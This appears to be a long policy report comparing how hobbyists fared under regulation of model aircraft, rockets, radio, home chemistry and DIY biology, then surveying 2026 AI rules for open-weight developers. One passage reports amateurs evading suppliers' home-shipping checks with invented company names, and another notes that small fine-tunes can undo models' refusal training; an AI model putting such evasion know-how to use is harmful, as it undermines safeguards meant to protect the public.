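Inhofe's provision for model aircraft was part of a $63 billion aviation bill, which Congress needed to pass after 23 temporary extensions. Few senators would have blocked that bill over model aircraft. The comparison with the rocket bill is imperfect, because the rocket bill came soon after the September 11 attacks and the model aircraft provision had little opposition. Still, an ally probably has a better chance with a small clause in a bill that many others need.

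Companies helped amateurs when both wanted the same result, as Marconi did in 1919. Amateurs cannot count on such help, because a company may stop opposing a bill once the bill no longer threatens its business.

#### A visible incident

Incidents explain the timing of rules better than their content. The Obama administration announced drone registration the same year a drone crashed at the White House. But injuries from home-made rockets led to a code that permitted factory-made ones, and the Senate subcommittee had finished its work on the 1912 radio bill before the *Titanic* sank.

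Officials also acted on fears of incidents that had not happened. Lautenberg objected on the basis of a hypothetical launch near an airport, and in 1994 ATF cited only the potential for accidents. A good safety record does little to answer such fears, because it describes people who were trying to be careful.

#### Newcomers outside the clubs

Newcomers were a serious problem for model aircraft flyers. By 2017, members of the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA) made up at most a quarter of the hobbyists registered with the FAA. AMA supported an education campaign called Know Before You Fly (McNabb), but it could not threaten nonmembers with expulsion.

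Far more people used small rockets outside the clubs than in them. NAR told ATF that it had just over 4,800 members, while the industry counted more than 1.5 million buyers of small motors in 2004. The exemption survived even though NAR had only about one member for every 300 buyers.

The likely reason is that most of the safety measures were built into the motor. A child who had never heard of NAR still bought a factory-made motor with a limited amount of propellant. AMA's rules worked only if the flyer knew and followed them. Newcomers therefore seem most likely to endanger an exemption when it depends on how people behave.

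### Olson on who organises

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a shared interest often fail to campaign for it because each member of a large group benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped pay for it.

Suppose a rule costs each of 100,000 hobbyists $20 a year, and a campaign costing $200,000 would certainly remove it. Together they would save $2 million in the first year. But if the chance of success rises in proportion to the money raised, one person's $20 adds only one chance in 10,000:

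$20 ÷ $200,000 = 0.0001

0.0001 × $20 = $0.002

A $20 contribution would save that person an expected fifth of a cent a year, so a self-interested hobbyist would keep the money and hope that others paid.

Small groups have less of this problem because one member may gain enough to pay for much of the campaign alone. Large groups need either compulsory membership or benefits that only contributors receive, which Olson called selective incentives. He argued that large lobbies are by-products of organisations that people join for other reasons.

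This theory fits the hobbies fairly well. The AMA and the rocket associations both offered insurance. The AMA also gave members access to club fields, and the rocket associations issued the certificates that members needed for large motors. Home chemists had no similar reason to join a national body. The theory also helps explain why businesses such as Gernsback's and United Nuclear spoke for hobbyists, since a seller could lose much more than any single customer.

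Some amateurs can also get around a restriction on their own, which gives them even less reason to organise. Many suppliers of biological materials refuse to ship to homes, but amateurs told Mehlman and colleagues that these suppliers do not check whether a business address is actually a home listed under an invented company name.

Olson's theory does much worse at explaining AMA's 90,000 letters. No single letter was likely to change the result, and a member who wrote nothing would have received the same exemption. Writing a letter takes little effort, but John Taylor's lawsuit took much more. He represented himself in a federal appeals court to challenge a registration rule with a $5 fee, and his victory benefited hundreds of thousands of people who had done nothing.

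Olson warned that his theory was not particularly useful for religious and philanthropic groups, and hobbyists may resemble them in caring about more than money. The theory also explains which groups organise, but that only partly explains which groups win. AMA was well organised in both 2012 and 2018, so organisation alone can't explain why the outcomes differed.

### Wilson on who pays

The political scientist James Q. Wilson looked instead at who gains from a policy and who pays for it. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of a book that Wilson edited, summarises the four possibilities:

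| | Many people pay | A few people pay |
|---|---|---|
| Many people gain | Majoritarian politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| A few people gain | Client politics | Interest-group politics |

In client politics, the few who gain have a strong reason to lobby, while everyone else loses too little to resist. Section 336 fit this description in 2012, when AMA's members gained a great deal and hardly anyone else noticed a loss. By 2018, the commercial drone industry believed the exemption was delaying its own rules. The dispute had become interest-group politics, with AMA on one side and airlines, drone companies and security officials on the other. This shift explains the repeal better than any decline in AMA's lobbying.

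An exemption seems safest when no powerful group needs what it protects. This also explains why amateurs kept the short waves in 1912, when hardly anyone else wanted them.

Wilson's categories predict less well elsewhere. The 2003 rocket bill would have given a small group a large benefit and exposed everyone else to a small, uncertain risk. It looked like client politics and should have passed quietly, but two senators blocked it. By contrast, Congress exempted chemistry sets, although the public record shows no lobbying by their makers.

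DeLong mentions the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that often nobody knows in advance whom a rule will burden. This applies to many supply rules. The Texas permit for laboratory flasks, for example, was aimed at drug-makers, and a curious adult might have learned of it only when trying to buy a flask.

Wilson's account of how agencies behave explains several of the exceptions. He describes officials as "defensive, threat-avoiding, scandal minimizing". A drug regulator, for example, fears approving a harmful drug more than delaying a useful one, because the public can more easily blame the agency for the first mistake. ATF had a similar reason to worry about a misused rocket, since launches that never took place would not lead to an inquiry. It exempted small motors for a more practical reason, to limit its own workload.

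### Asking ATF for a ruling

In 1994, AeroTech wrote to ATF to clarify its rules, and ATF's replies brought the company's whole product range under the explosives law. Rocket flyers could learn from this that it is safer not to ask an agency what its rules mean.

The questions began with a fire-code committee, not with AeroTech. In 1993 the committee was drafting a code for high-power rockets, according to the *Joint Communiqué of the High Power Rocket Manufacturers and Dealers Association* (1994), issued jointly with the Tripoli Rocketry Association. Members from outside the hobby asked how ATF regulated the purchase and storage of large motors. The committee wanted an answer before it continued, and ATF's own representative suggested writing to headquarters. A manufacturer sent two letters and the trade association sent one.

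ATF had also noticed that the hobby was growing. Its representatives said high-power rocketry had reached a "degree of public exposure and adverse incident potential" that compelled the agency to draw a line. ATF did not need a new law to do this because the propellant was already on its list of explosives.

Without the letters, ATF would probably have set a limit within a few years, since the committee needed an answer and the hobby was still growing. The 2002 explosives law would almost certainly have raised the question again. The letters may have brought the rules sooner and made them stricter. At the April meeting, ATF's representatives blamed a clerical error and said reload kits would be exempt if each piece of propellant weighed no more than 62.5 grams. ATF's written reply in June withdrew that assurance.

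At first the rules were less burdensome than they later became. A user permit cost $20 for the first year and $10 for every three years after that. Someone who bought a motor at a launch in their home state and used it there did not need a permit. Storage was harder, because flyers had to keep large motors in an approved explosives store.

The 1994 correspondence later helped the hobbyists in court. ATF called its letters "inartfully drafted", but Walton (2004) ruled in *Tripoli Rocketry Ass'n v. United States Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms* that the agency could not abandon them without public comment.

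The FAA also gave Section 336 a narrower reading after people asked about it. The FAA (2014) said it published its interpretation because it had received "many inquiries" about the section. It would probably have had to explain it eventually, because it could not enforce the law against drone users without deciding who was exempt.

### Winning too broad an exemption

Section 336 is the clearest example of a victory that later backfired, though AMA had not asked Congress to exempt everyone. The section set five conditions, and the D.C. Circuit (2018) called it a "safe harbor" for aircraft that met all of them. But the same court's 2017 ruling in Taylor's case had freed hobbyists in general from registration, which gave Congress and the FAA a strong reason to change the law.

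In 2012 Hanson warned AMA members that their victory might not be final, saying it "may only be one bite of the apple". Flying reported that by 2018 the FAA, the Defense Department and some members of Congress wanted to change the section.

Without Section 336, hobbyists would probably have had to register continuously from December 2015, and Remote ID would probably still have followed. The section kept them free of registration for less than seven months, but for more than six years it restricted other new FAA rules, some of which might have been harsh. AMA's members therefore gained a real but temporary benefit.

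The Section 336 exemption might have lasted longer if Congress had limited it to association members or to flights at club fields. The FAA could then have regulated most camera drones without restricting the clubs. Europe's separate authorisations for model clubs suggest that such an arrangement can work. Even so, some members would probably have had to comply with Remote ID, because security officials wanted all civilian drones to broadcast.

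### Provoking the public

Josiah Zayner injected himself with gene-editing material in 2017, and California passed its law on gene therapy kits less than two years later. Zayner thinks he is the reason for the law, according to Futurism's *New Law Requires “Not for Humans” Label Added to DIY CRISPR Kits*. The timing and the law's subject make this plausible, though his interest in being famous also gave him a reason to claim it.

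Zayner's stunt had little effect on what hobbyists could legally do, since California required only a notice from sellers. MIT Technology Review reported in *Don't change your DNA at home, says America's first CRISPR law* that another company, Ascendance Biomedical, later said it planned to sell gene treatments to the public. The FDA would therefore probably have issued its warning about such sales even without Zayner, but California might never have written its notice requirement.

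The German warning came nine months before Zayner's injection, so the injection did not cause the German crackdown. Angry words alone seem to have had even less effect. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* describes a 2010 speech in which Meredith Patterson read a "Biopunk Manifesto" that attacked the precautionary principle (the idea that people should avoid uncertain but serious risks) as a paternalistic attempt to silence researchers. No known American rule followed from the speech, and the FBI was building friendly relations with amateur biologists at the time.

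Provocation could still harm hobbyists in ways that are harder to trace. A cautious supplier might stop selling to private customers, or an official might decide not to meet with hobbyists.

### Limits of the comparison

Fifteen episodes are too few to separate five explanations, especially because the episodes are connected. The same rocket associations appear in several rows, and Section 336 could not have been repealed if hobbyists had not first won it. Fourteen of the episodes are American, and a country with stronger party discipline or weaker courts might treat hobbyists differently.

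Some groups barely tried to influence the rules, so their cases provide little evidence about whether advocacy works. German amateur biologists told Eireiner that they had little or no contact with regulators. Several organisers thought reaching out would make officials more accepting, but there is no German campaign to test this against.

The five hobbies are also well known because enough people continued them to keep magazines, associations and archives. A hobby that a ban destroyed in its first years would probably have left few records, so the table may make hobbyists look more successful than they usually are. Even in rocketry, most surviving accounts come from the association that gave up home-made motors. The teenagers who wanted to keep making them left almost no record of what they asked for.

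## Did the restrictions prevent harm, and what did they cost?

Some controls on drug-making chemicals cut drug use sharply, but often only for months or a few years. Much less evidence exists about the rules that hobbyists noticed most. Drones have rarely hit aircraft, but nobody has shown that registration or Remote ID is the reason. The records for rockets and amateur biology are too thin to show whether the rules prevented harm. The burden on hobbyists is also poorly measured, because officials can count licence fees but not the projects people gave up.

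### Drug-making chemicals

The best studies concern precursors, the chemicals that producers turn into illegal drugs. In *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (2025), Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray reviewed 26 studies of 37 measures and judged 14 of the measures effective. Nearly all the studies tracked an outcome such as price or hospital admissions before and after a rule began and looked for a break in the trend. Some other event could have caused the break, which the reviewers considered a high risk in seven studies.

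Some of the effects were large:

| Measure | Drug | Effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal controls on chemical sellers, 1989 | Heroin | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | Two to five years |
| The same controls | Cocaine | Price up 36%, purity down 4% | One to two years |
| Closure of a chemical supplier, 1995 | Methamphetamine | Hospital admissions down 50% | About 18 months |
| Control of sodium permanganate, 2006 | Cocaine | Past-year use down 32% | At least seven years |

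After the 1995 closure, the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%, but the price returned to its earlier level within four months. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found no substantial drop in property or violent crime. Another team credited a 1995 federal law with a 48% fall in methamphetamine admissions to California hospitals. The review counts the law and the closure as separate successes, though the two teams may have measured the same fall.

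Much of the other evidence comes from one research group led by James Cunningham, and Giommoni has reviewed twelve of its studies separately. The 2025 review suggests a good check on the group's most striking result. Other countries also import South American cocaine, so if the 2006 control disrupted production, their markets should have changed too.

The reviewers rated five of ten controls on wholesalers effective, compared with seven of 25 controls on shops. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared states that limited cold medicines that people could turn into methamphetamine with states that did not yet have such limits. The limits reduced the number of drug laboratories by 36% but had no detectable effect on methamphetamine's price or consumption. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found much the same when Mississippi made these medicines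 prescription-only.

Imports explain most of this. One study in the review estimated that the controls more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States, but that supplies from Mexico offset 62% to 83% of the effect on prices. Midgette and Reuter (2024) link a later rise in methamphetamine deaths to large-scale Mexican production, which made the drug stronger, cheaper and easier to get. Closing a home laboratory still protects the neighbours from fire and fumes, even if drug use stays the same.

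The effect of retail limits on crime is unsettled. A working paper by D'Este found that the limits cut property and violent crime by 8% to 16%, but according to the 2025 review, a later paper by the same economist found a rise of about 3%.

The review's most relevant finding for home chemists is that cocaine seizures fell by 29% after a 1992 rule put sulphuric and hydrochloric acid on a federal control list, but the drug's price and purity did not change. The review does not cover the 2007 rule on iodine or the Texas permit for laboratory flasks.

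### Explosives precursors

The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), a report by scientific advisers to the US government, compared four ways to control retail sales of explosives precursors: a ban, a licence, a register of purchases, and existing law plus extra measures such as staff training. It found that none was clearly best. A stricter rule would probably stop more attackers, but it would also block more lawful buyers and give attackers more reason to switch materials.

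A serious problem with restricting precursor chemicals is that bombers can switch to other materials or methods. When the authorities in Northern Ireland restricted individual chemicals, the Provisional IRA changed its methods and kept doing as much damage. In the United States, most explosives incidents involved commercial explosives, gunpowder or firework mixtures, which a precursor rule would not affect.

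The committee also ranked 28 chemicals by priority and put ammonium perchlorate, the main ingredient of composite rocket propellant, in the lowest of three groups. This gives rocket flyers some support, but the committee was ranking chemicals for their role in home-made bombs and did not consider the use of rockets as weapons.

Since 2014, Europe has restricted private purchases of chemicals that can be used to make explosives. In the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), 12 national authorities, or 70% of those that reported on the question, said the amount available to the public had noticeably fallen. The Commission also credited the rules with helping to prevent attacks, but it relied largely on surveys of officials and businesses, which cannot show how many attacks there would have been without the rules. Terrorists used home-made explosives in Paris, Brussels and Manchester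 after the rules took effect, and some attackers bought restricted chemicals by pretending to be professional users.

EU lawmakers concluded in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) that the earlier limits had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring" explosives precursors, and tightened the limits. An evaluation of the tighter rules was under way in November 2025, according to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025).

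### Drone sightings and collisions

By June 2019 the FAA had received more than 8,700 reports of drones flying unsafely or in prohibited areas, according to Claims Journal's *Report of Drone Strike on News Chopper Reveals Other Incidents* (2020). Carey reported in *NTSB Counts Three Confirmed And Three Suspected Drone Collisions* that accident investigators had confirmed only three collisions in the United States since 2017 and suspected three more, none of them fatal. A worldwide database described by the Flight Safety Foundation listed 17 suspected or confirmed collisions among more than 3,700 reports.

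Even a pilot's report of a collision can be wrong. In June 2026 a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone near New York's JFK airport, but inspectors found no sign of a strike, according to ABC News' *JetBlue flight reports striking drone while landing at JFK* (2026). But in January 2025 a drone did make a hole in the wing of a firefighting aircraft in California.

The Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA) classed only 3.5% of the FAA's early drone reports as near misses. This was partly a criticism of what the agency had counted. The FAA had described the reports as close calls, but *AMA Responds to the FAA’s Drone Sighting Report* found military crashes and a UFO sighting among them. AMA got similar results from later batches, classing 44 of 1,270 reports in a 2017 release as near misses, according to Popular Science's *96 percent of pilot-reported drone sightings are totally benign*.

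*Drone Sightings and Close Encounters* (2015), from Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone, classed 35.5% of 921 incidents as close encounters, ten times AMA's figure. AMA had looked for reports that explicitly mentioned a near miss or close call, while the Bard researchers included any case in which the drone came close enough for a possible collision. AMA's method would leave out a report in which a pilot described a drone passing just below the wing but didn't call it a near miss. AMA also had an interest in a low figure.

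A joint team from the FAA, pilots' groups, DJI and AMA later agreed that the vast majority of sightings posed little or no risk. But General Aviation News (2018) reported that the team also warned against firm conclusions, because the data contained too many "inconsistencies and unknowns".

The sightings are weak evidence of whether registration worked. AMA noted that monthly sighting reports had fallen since August 2015 even as people bought up to a million new drones, according to General Aviation News' *Updated analysis shows drop in UAS sightings* (2016). Registration began in December 2015, so it did not start the decline. AMA credited education, but its figures ended in January and reports normally peak in warm weather, so the season could explain much of the fall.

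The 2017 collision between a drone and an Army helicopter, the first confirmed in the United States, also shows that rules don't always prevent collisions. The flyer was in Brooklyn, 2.5 miles from the helicopter, and was violating a temporary ban on civilian flights in the area. At that distance, he could not have kept the drone in sight, as Section 336 required.

Remote ID should help the police find such people, but *Drones* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the police agencies it contacted knew little about the system. It also found that police organisations had received no guidance on it from the FAA, and that local forces might lack the equipment to read the signals. The FAA had promised police a database, but nearly a year later local officers still could not use it themselves, according to Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection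 tool*. Hobbyists were therefore paying for the system before most local police could benefit from it.

### Rockets and amateur biology

Lynch and colleagues' count of burns ends in 1992, so the available injury figures cannot show whether rocketry became more dangerous after the 2009 court ruling. Burn counts would also be a poor test of the permits, which were mainly meant to prevent theft and misuse. A useful study would compare thefts, misuse and injuries involving large composite motors in the years just before and after the ruling.

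ATF has not relisted the propellant. This suggests that officials have not seen a serious new problem, but the agency may also be reluctant to litigate the issue again after losing in court.

Officials worried that someone might create or release a dangerous germ at home, but the known incidents in amateur biology have been much less serious. The best-known are the contaminated kit in Bavaria, Zayner's self-injection and the false alarm over Steve Kurtz. The absence of a known disaster in Germany is weak evidence that its ban prevented one, because the United States allows far more home experiments and has had no known disaster either.

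However, nobody keeps a register of American home experiments, so a minor infection or an escaped organism could easily go unnoticed. Past experience is also a poor guide to future risk, because gene editing at home is still fairly new.

### Why a quiet record proves little

If a disaster is rare enough, many years can pass without one whether or not a rule works. Suppose that attacks with large hobby rockets would happen once every 20 years on average without permits, and that permits would halve the risk to once every 40 years. If attacks happen independently of each other, the chances of seeing none in the 17 years after the 2009 ruling are:

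without permits: e^(−17/20) ≈ 43%

with permits: e^(−17/40) ≈ 65%

A period without incidents is quite likely whether or not ending the permits doubled the danger, so it would hardly help us decide which is true. A period without incidents under a strict rule would not show that the rule had worked, either.

Officials often avoid this problem with a break-even calculation. If a rule costs $10 million a year and an attack would cost $1 billion, the rule pays for itself by preventing one attack a century. The calculation shows how effective the rule needs to be, but someone still has to judge whether it is that effective.

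Other evidence can help with that judgement. Some European authorities send test customers to shops to see whether staff follow the rules on precursors, which reveals weaknesses without waiting for an attack. The National Academies committee wanted laboratory-checked records of the materials in each bomb, which would show whether attackers use the regulated chemicals. Receivers near airports can record how close drones come to aircraft, so researchers need not rely on pilots' estimates. Published experiments can show outsiders how much damage a rocket or drone could do, whereas ATF's rocket tests are largely classified.

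### Fees and lost activity

The fees are mostly small. A British licence for restricted chemicals costs about £13 a year if it lasts the full three years. But according to the page *Licensing for home users of poisons and explosive precursors*, the government will automatically refuse an application, and keep the fee, if a safer alternative exists for the stated use.

The European Commission's 2018 assessment found that most EU countries with licences for restricted chemicals charged between €12 and €45. Approval rates ranged from 86% in one country to 1% in another, where the licence was in effect a ban. Some shops stopped selling the chemicals even in countries that still allowed private sales.

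Applications also fell in some countries after the first year. The Commission took this as a sign that people had found substitutes, but some may have given up their experiments instead. It also noted that businesses had reported no significant losses, but those reports didn't cover the effects on their former customers.

Membership and licence figures show no collapse in organised model flying or amateur radio. The Academy of Model Aeronautics had about 180,000 members in 2015, before drone registration began, and about 200,000 by 2018. The number of licensed American radio amateurs rose more than eightfold between 1913 and 1922. But both hobbies might have grown faster without the rules, and the academy's figures predate Remote ID and leave out people who flew alone.

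### Inventions and careers

Amateurs have produced useful knowledge, most famously by showing that short radio waves could cross the Atlantic. They made that discovery after the 1912 Act had confined them to short waves, so restrictions do not always prevent invention. The surveys that Torrance and von Hippel cite measure how many people innovate at home, but not how many projects rules have stopped.

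Claims that the restrictions kept people from becoming scientists rely heavily on memory. WHYY notes that childhood chemistry sets come up often in the obituaries of Nobel laureates. The sets may well have inspired some of them, but children who already liked science were also more likely to ask for one. These obituaries also leave out people who had chemistry sets as children and went into other careers.

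A fairer test would compare similar children with and without access to a hobby. California's seizure of model rocket motors in the 1960s might provide one, if researchers could find out whether children there became engineers less often than children in states that allowed the motors. California's large aerospace industry would still make the comparison difficult.

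## What do AI rules require of independent and open-weight developers?

As of December 2026, no frontier AI law in force in the European Union or the United States requires a hobbyist to get permission before downloading, modifying or publishing a model. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open models from some of its paperwork. California's law has no such exemption, but its thresholds are too high to cover small developers. Congress is considering much stronger rules but has not passed any.

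Two examples help to show whom the rules cover. In the first, a small company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and publishes the weights. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. In the second, a hobbyist downloads that model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here 100 million tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 100 million ≈ 4.2 × 10^19 operations

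The company used 150,000 times as much computation as the hobbyist. A single A100 chip could do the hobbyist's computation in about a day and a half, although a model this size fits in one chip's memory only if the hobbyist compresses it.

### Europe's exemption for open models

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an approximate lower limit of 10^23 operations for models that generate text, speech, images or video. The company's 70-billion-parameter model is well above that limit.

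Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model normally has four main duties. It must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The act exempts open-source providers from the first two duties but not from the copyright policy or the data summary. Open-source providers based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there.

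Some open-weight models do not count as open source in Europe. The provider must publish information about the model's architecture and use as well as the weights, and can't charge for the model. The licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it restricts companies with very many users.

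The exemption ends when a model presents "systemic risk", which the act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The provider then has to notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can argue to the Commission that its model is not dangerous despite the computation used.

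If the company in the example had trained the same model on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, it would have passed 10^25 operations and lost the exemption. Incident reporting would then be particularly difficult, because a developer cannot see what people do with copies of the model that they run on their own computers.

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says the European Commission's enforcement powers over the largest models begin on August 2, 2026. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

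The act's duties for users of AI systems do not apply to people who use them for purely personal, non-professional purposes, which comes close to an exemption for hobbyists. But the act does cover models that someone supplies "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. This condition probably excludes many hobbyists who publish models, although the guidelines also give uploading a model to a public repository as an example of putting it on the market. Someone who publishes models under a company's name, or to attract clients, may still be covered.

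### When does a modifier become a provider?

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If every modification counted, thousands of people who fine-tune open models would become providers and have to write copyright policies.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the threshold is:

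6.3 × 10^24 ÷ 3 = 2.1 × 10^24 operations

The hobbyist would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it, 50,000 times as many as in the example.

Developers do not always disclose how much computation they used. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the figure, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. The second figure is much easier to reach. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it corresponds to about 79 billion tokens, which is nearly 800 times the hobbyist's 100 million, but a well-funded start-up could manage it.

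A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the changes and the new training data, unless the original model presents systemic risk, in which case they take on the full set of safety duties.

The Commission's one-third test is clear enough for hobbyists to apply, but computation is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. A small fine-tune can undo much of the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The test would not cover that change, but it could cover someone who used far more computation to train the model in Finnish.

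### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. These "frontier developers" must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those whose annual revenue, including their affiliates', exceeds $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have further duties.

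California's AI safety law mainly requires a company to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that these are outcomes that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The plan must describe how the company protects *unreleased* weights, so the law does not treat publishing weights as a security failure.

SB 53 does not mention hobbyists and has no open-source exemption. The company in the example used about one-sixteenth of the 10^26 operations needed to come under the law. An open-weight developer that passed that threshold would have the same duties as a company that kept its weights secret. The law's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers, which makes the duties of smaller frontier developers hard to enforce.

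The law counts someone as a frontier developer only if they themselves used, or intend to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a huge model with a few days of computing is therefore not covered.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended in 2026, it follows California's approach and uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

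SB 315, which Illinois's legislature passed in May 2026, also requires incident reports, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Rep. Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related, so a developer far below California's threshold will probably be outside the Illinois law too.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

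Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with four cosponsors. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the core of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that appeared seven weeks earlier. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations and adds two higher tiers. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years, and a company must exceed both amounts to enter a tier:

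| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety plan; pass a yearly outside audit; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

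The spending test protects smaller open-weight companies better than a revenue test alone. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $200 million in AI spending would be in the lowest tier even if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The company in the example would not be in any tier.

The bill has no exemption for open weights. It counts "releasing a model weight" as a substantial modification if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had offered a frontier model only through its own website would therefore have to publish a new report before or when it released the weights, but it would not have to wait for anyone's approval.

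### Would fine-tuning make someone a frontier developer?

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and a hobbyist fine-tunes it with another 10^20. The hobbyist's version is probably a frontier model under the July bill, which adds together the operations used in the original training and any later fine-tuning. Whether the hobbyist is a frontier developer is less clear.

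The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold. The hobbyist's own computation is a millionth of that threshold, so the hobbyist qualifies only if the quantity also includes the computation the company used for the original training.

The phrase about computing power is better read as referring to the developer's own share. Every frontier model has, by definition, taken more than 10^26 operations to train, so the phrase would otherwise be redundant. This reading also fits the bill's instruction that officials should set thresholds to leave out developers whose activities pose no catastrophic risk.

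However, the bill lacks California's explicit wording on this point. The summary from Trahan's office makes the second reading easier, because it describes a frontier developer as any entity that has trained "such a model" without specifying whose computation counts. The definition also mistakenly refers to a nonexistent "subsection (l)", presumably meaning the twelfth definition, since *l* is the twelfth letter. The bill does not specify whether an individual counts as an "entity".

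Under the second reading, the hobbyist would be in the lowest tier. The required report covers matters such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, and many hobbyists already publish similar information with their models. The penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation is much more worrying. A court would probably spare the hobbyist, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence, such as California's wording or a version of Europe's one-third test.

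### Emergency orders and copies

The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

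Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also apply to modified versions of the model. The bill's list of modifications includes fine-tuning, merging with another model, and quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to shrink it), all of which hobbyists do. An order would even cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's output.

An order binds a much shorter list of people: the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them. American courts use nearly the same words for injunctions, which generally don't bind people who act independently. A hobbyist who has no connection to the developer and runs a modified copy at home would therefore probably not violate the order, even though it would apply to the model.

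The operator of a website that hosted the weights for the developer would face more legal risk. Once the operator knew of the order, continuing to offer the files could be seen as acting in concert with the developer. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison. Few hosts would take that risk, so an emergency order could affect hobbyists as a supply rule does, by removing the model from the places where they normally download it, though they would keep any copies they already had.

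### Do the newer bills require permission to publish weights?

By early December, Congress had two more proposals and a revised FRONTIER Act to consider. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act at about the same time.

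In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the MONITOR Act with the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Critics of the SAFE AI Act say it would require developers to get permission before they publish weights, but that description seems to fit the MONITOR Act better.

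The SAFE AI Act would let a developer release a model that passed its tests unless the government objected, while the MONITOR Act would require the developer to wait for approval. The difference may be small in practice for open-weight developers. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that was unsure about a model would have a stronger reason to block its release in advance.

Two other parts of the SAFE AI Act could matter to open-weight developers. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and an open-weight developer cannot repair every copy of a faulty model. It would also let federal evaluators require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

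The proposal targets frontier companies, not hobbyists. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. As with the FRONTIER Act, the effect on people who fine-tune models will depend on how the final version defines "developer."

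Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, and Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". By contrast, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from creating new duties for AI developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Its definition of a developer had no compute threshold for this purpose, so it would have protected small developers as well as large ones. Under the current bills, an independent developer would still have to keep track of each state's laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the state bills with the EU's rules, finds that governments disagree on key definitions and on whom the rules should cover.

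### The June export order

The American government's strongest restriction on AI models in 2026 came from export law. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

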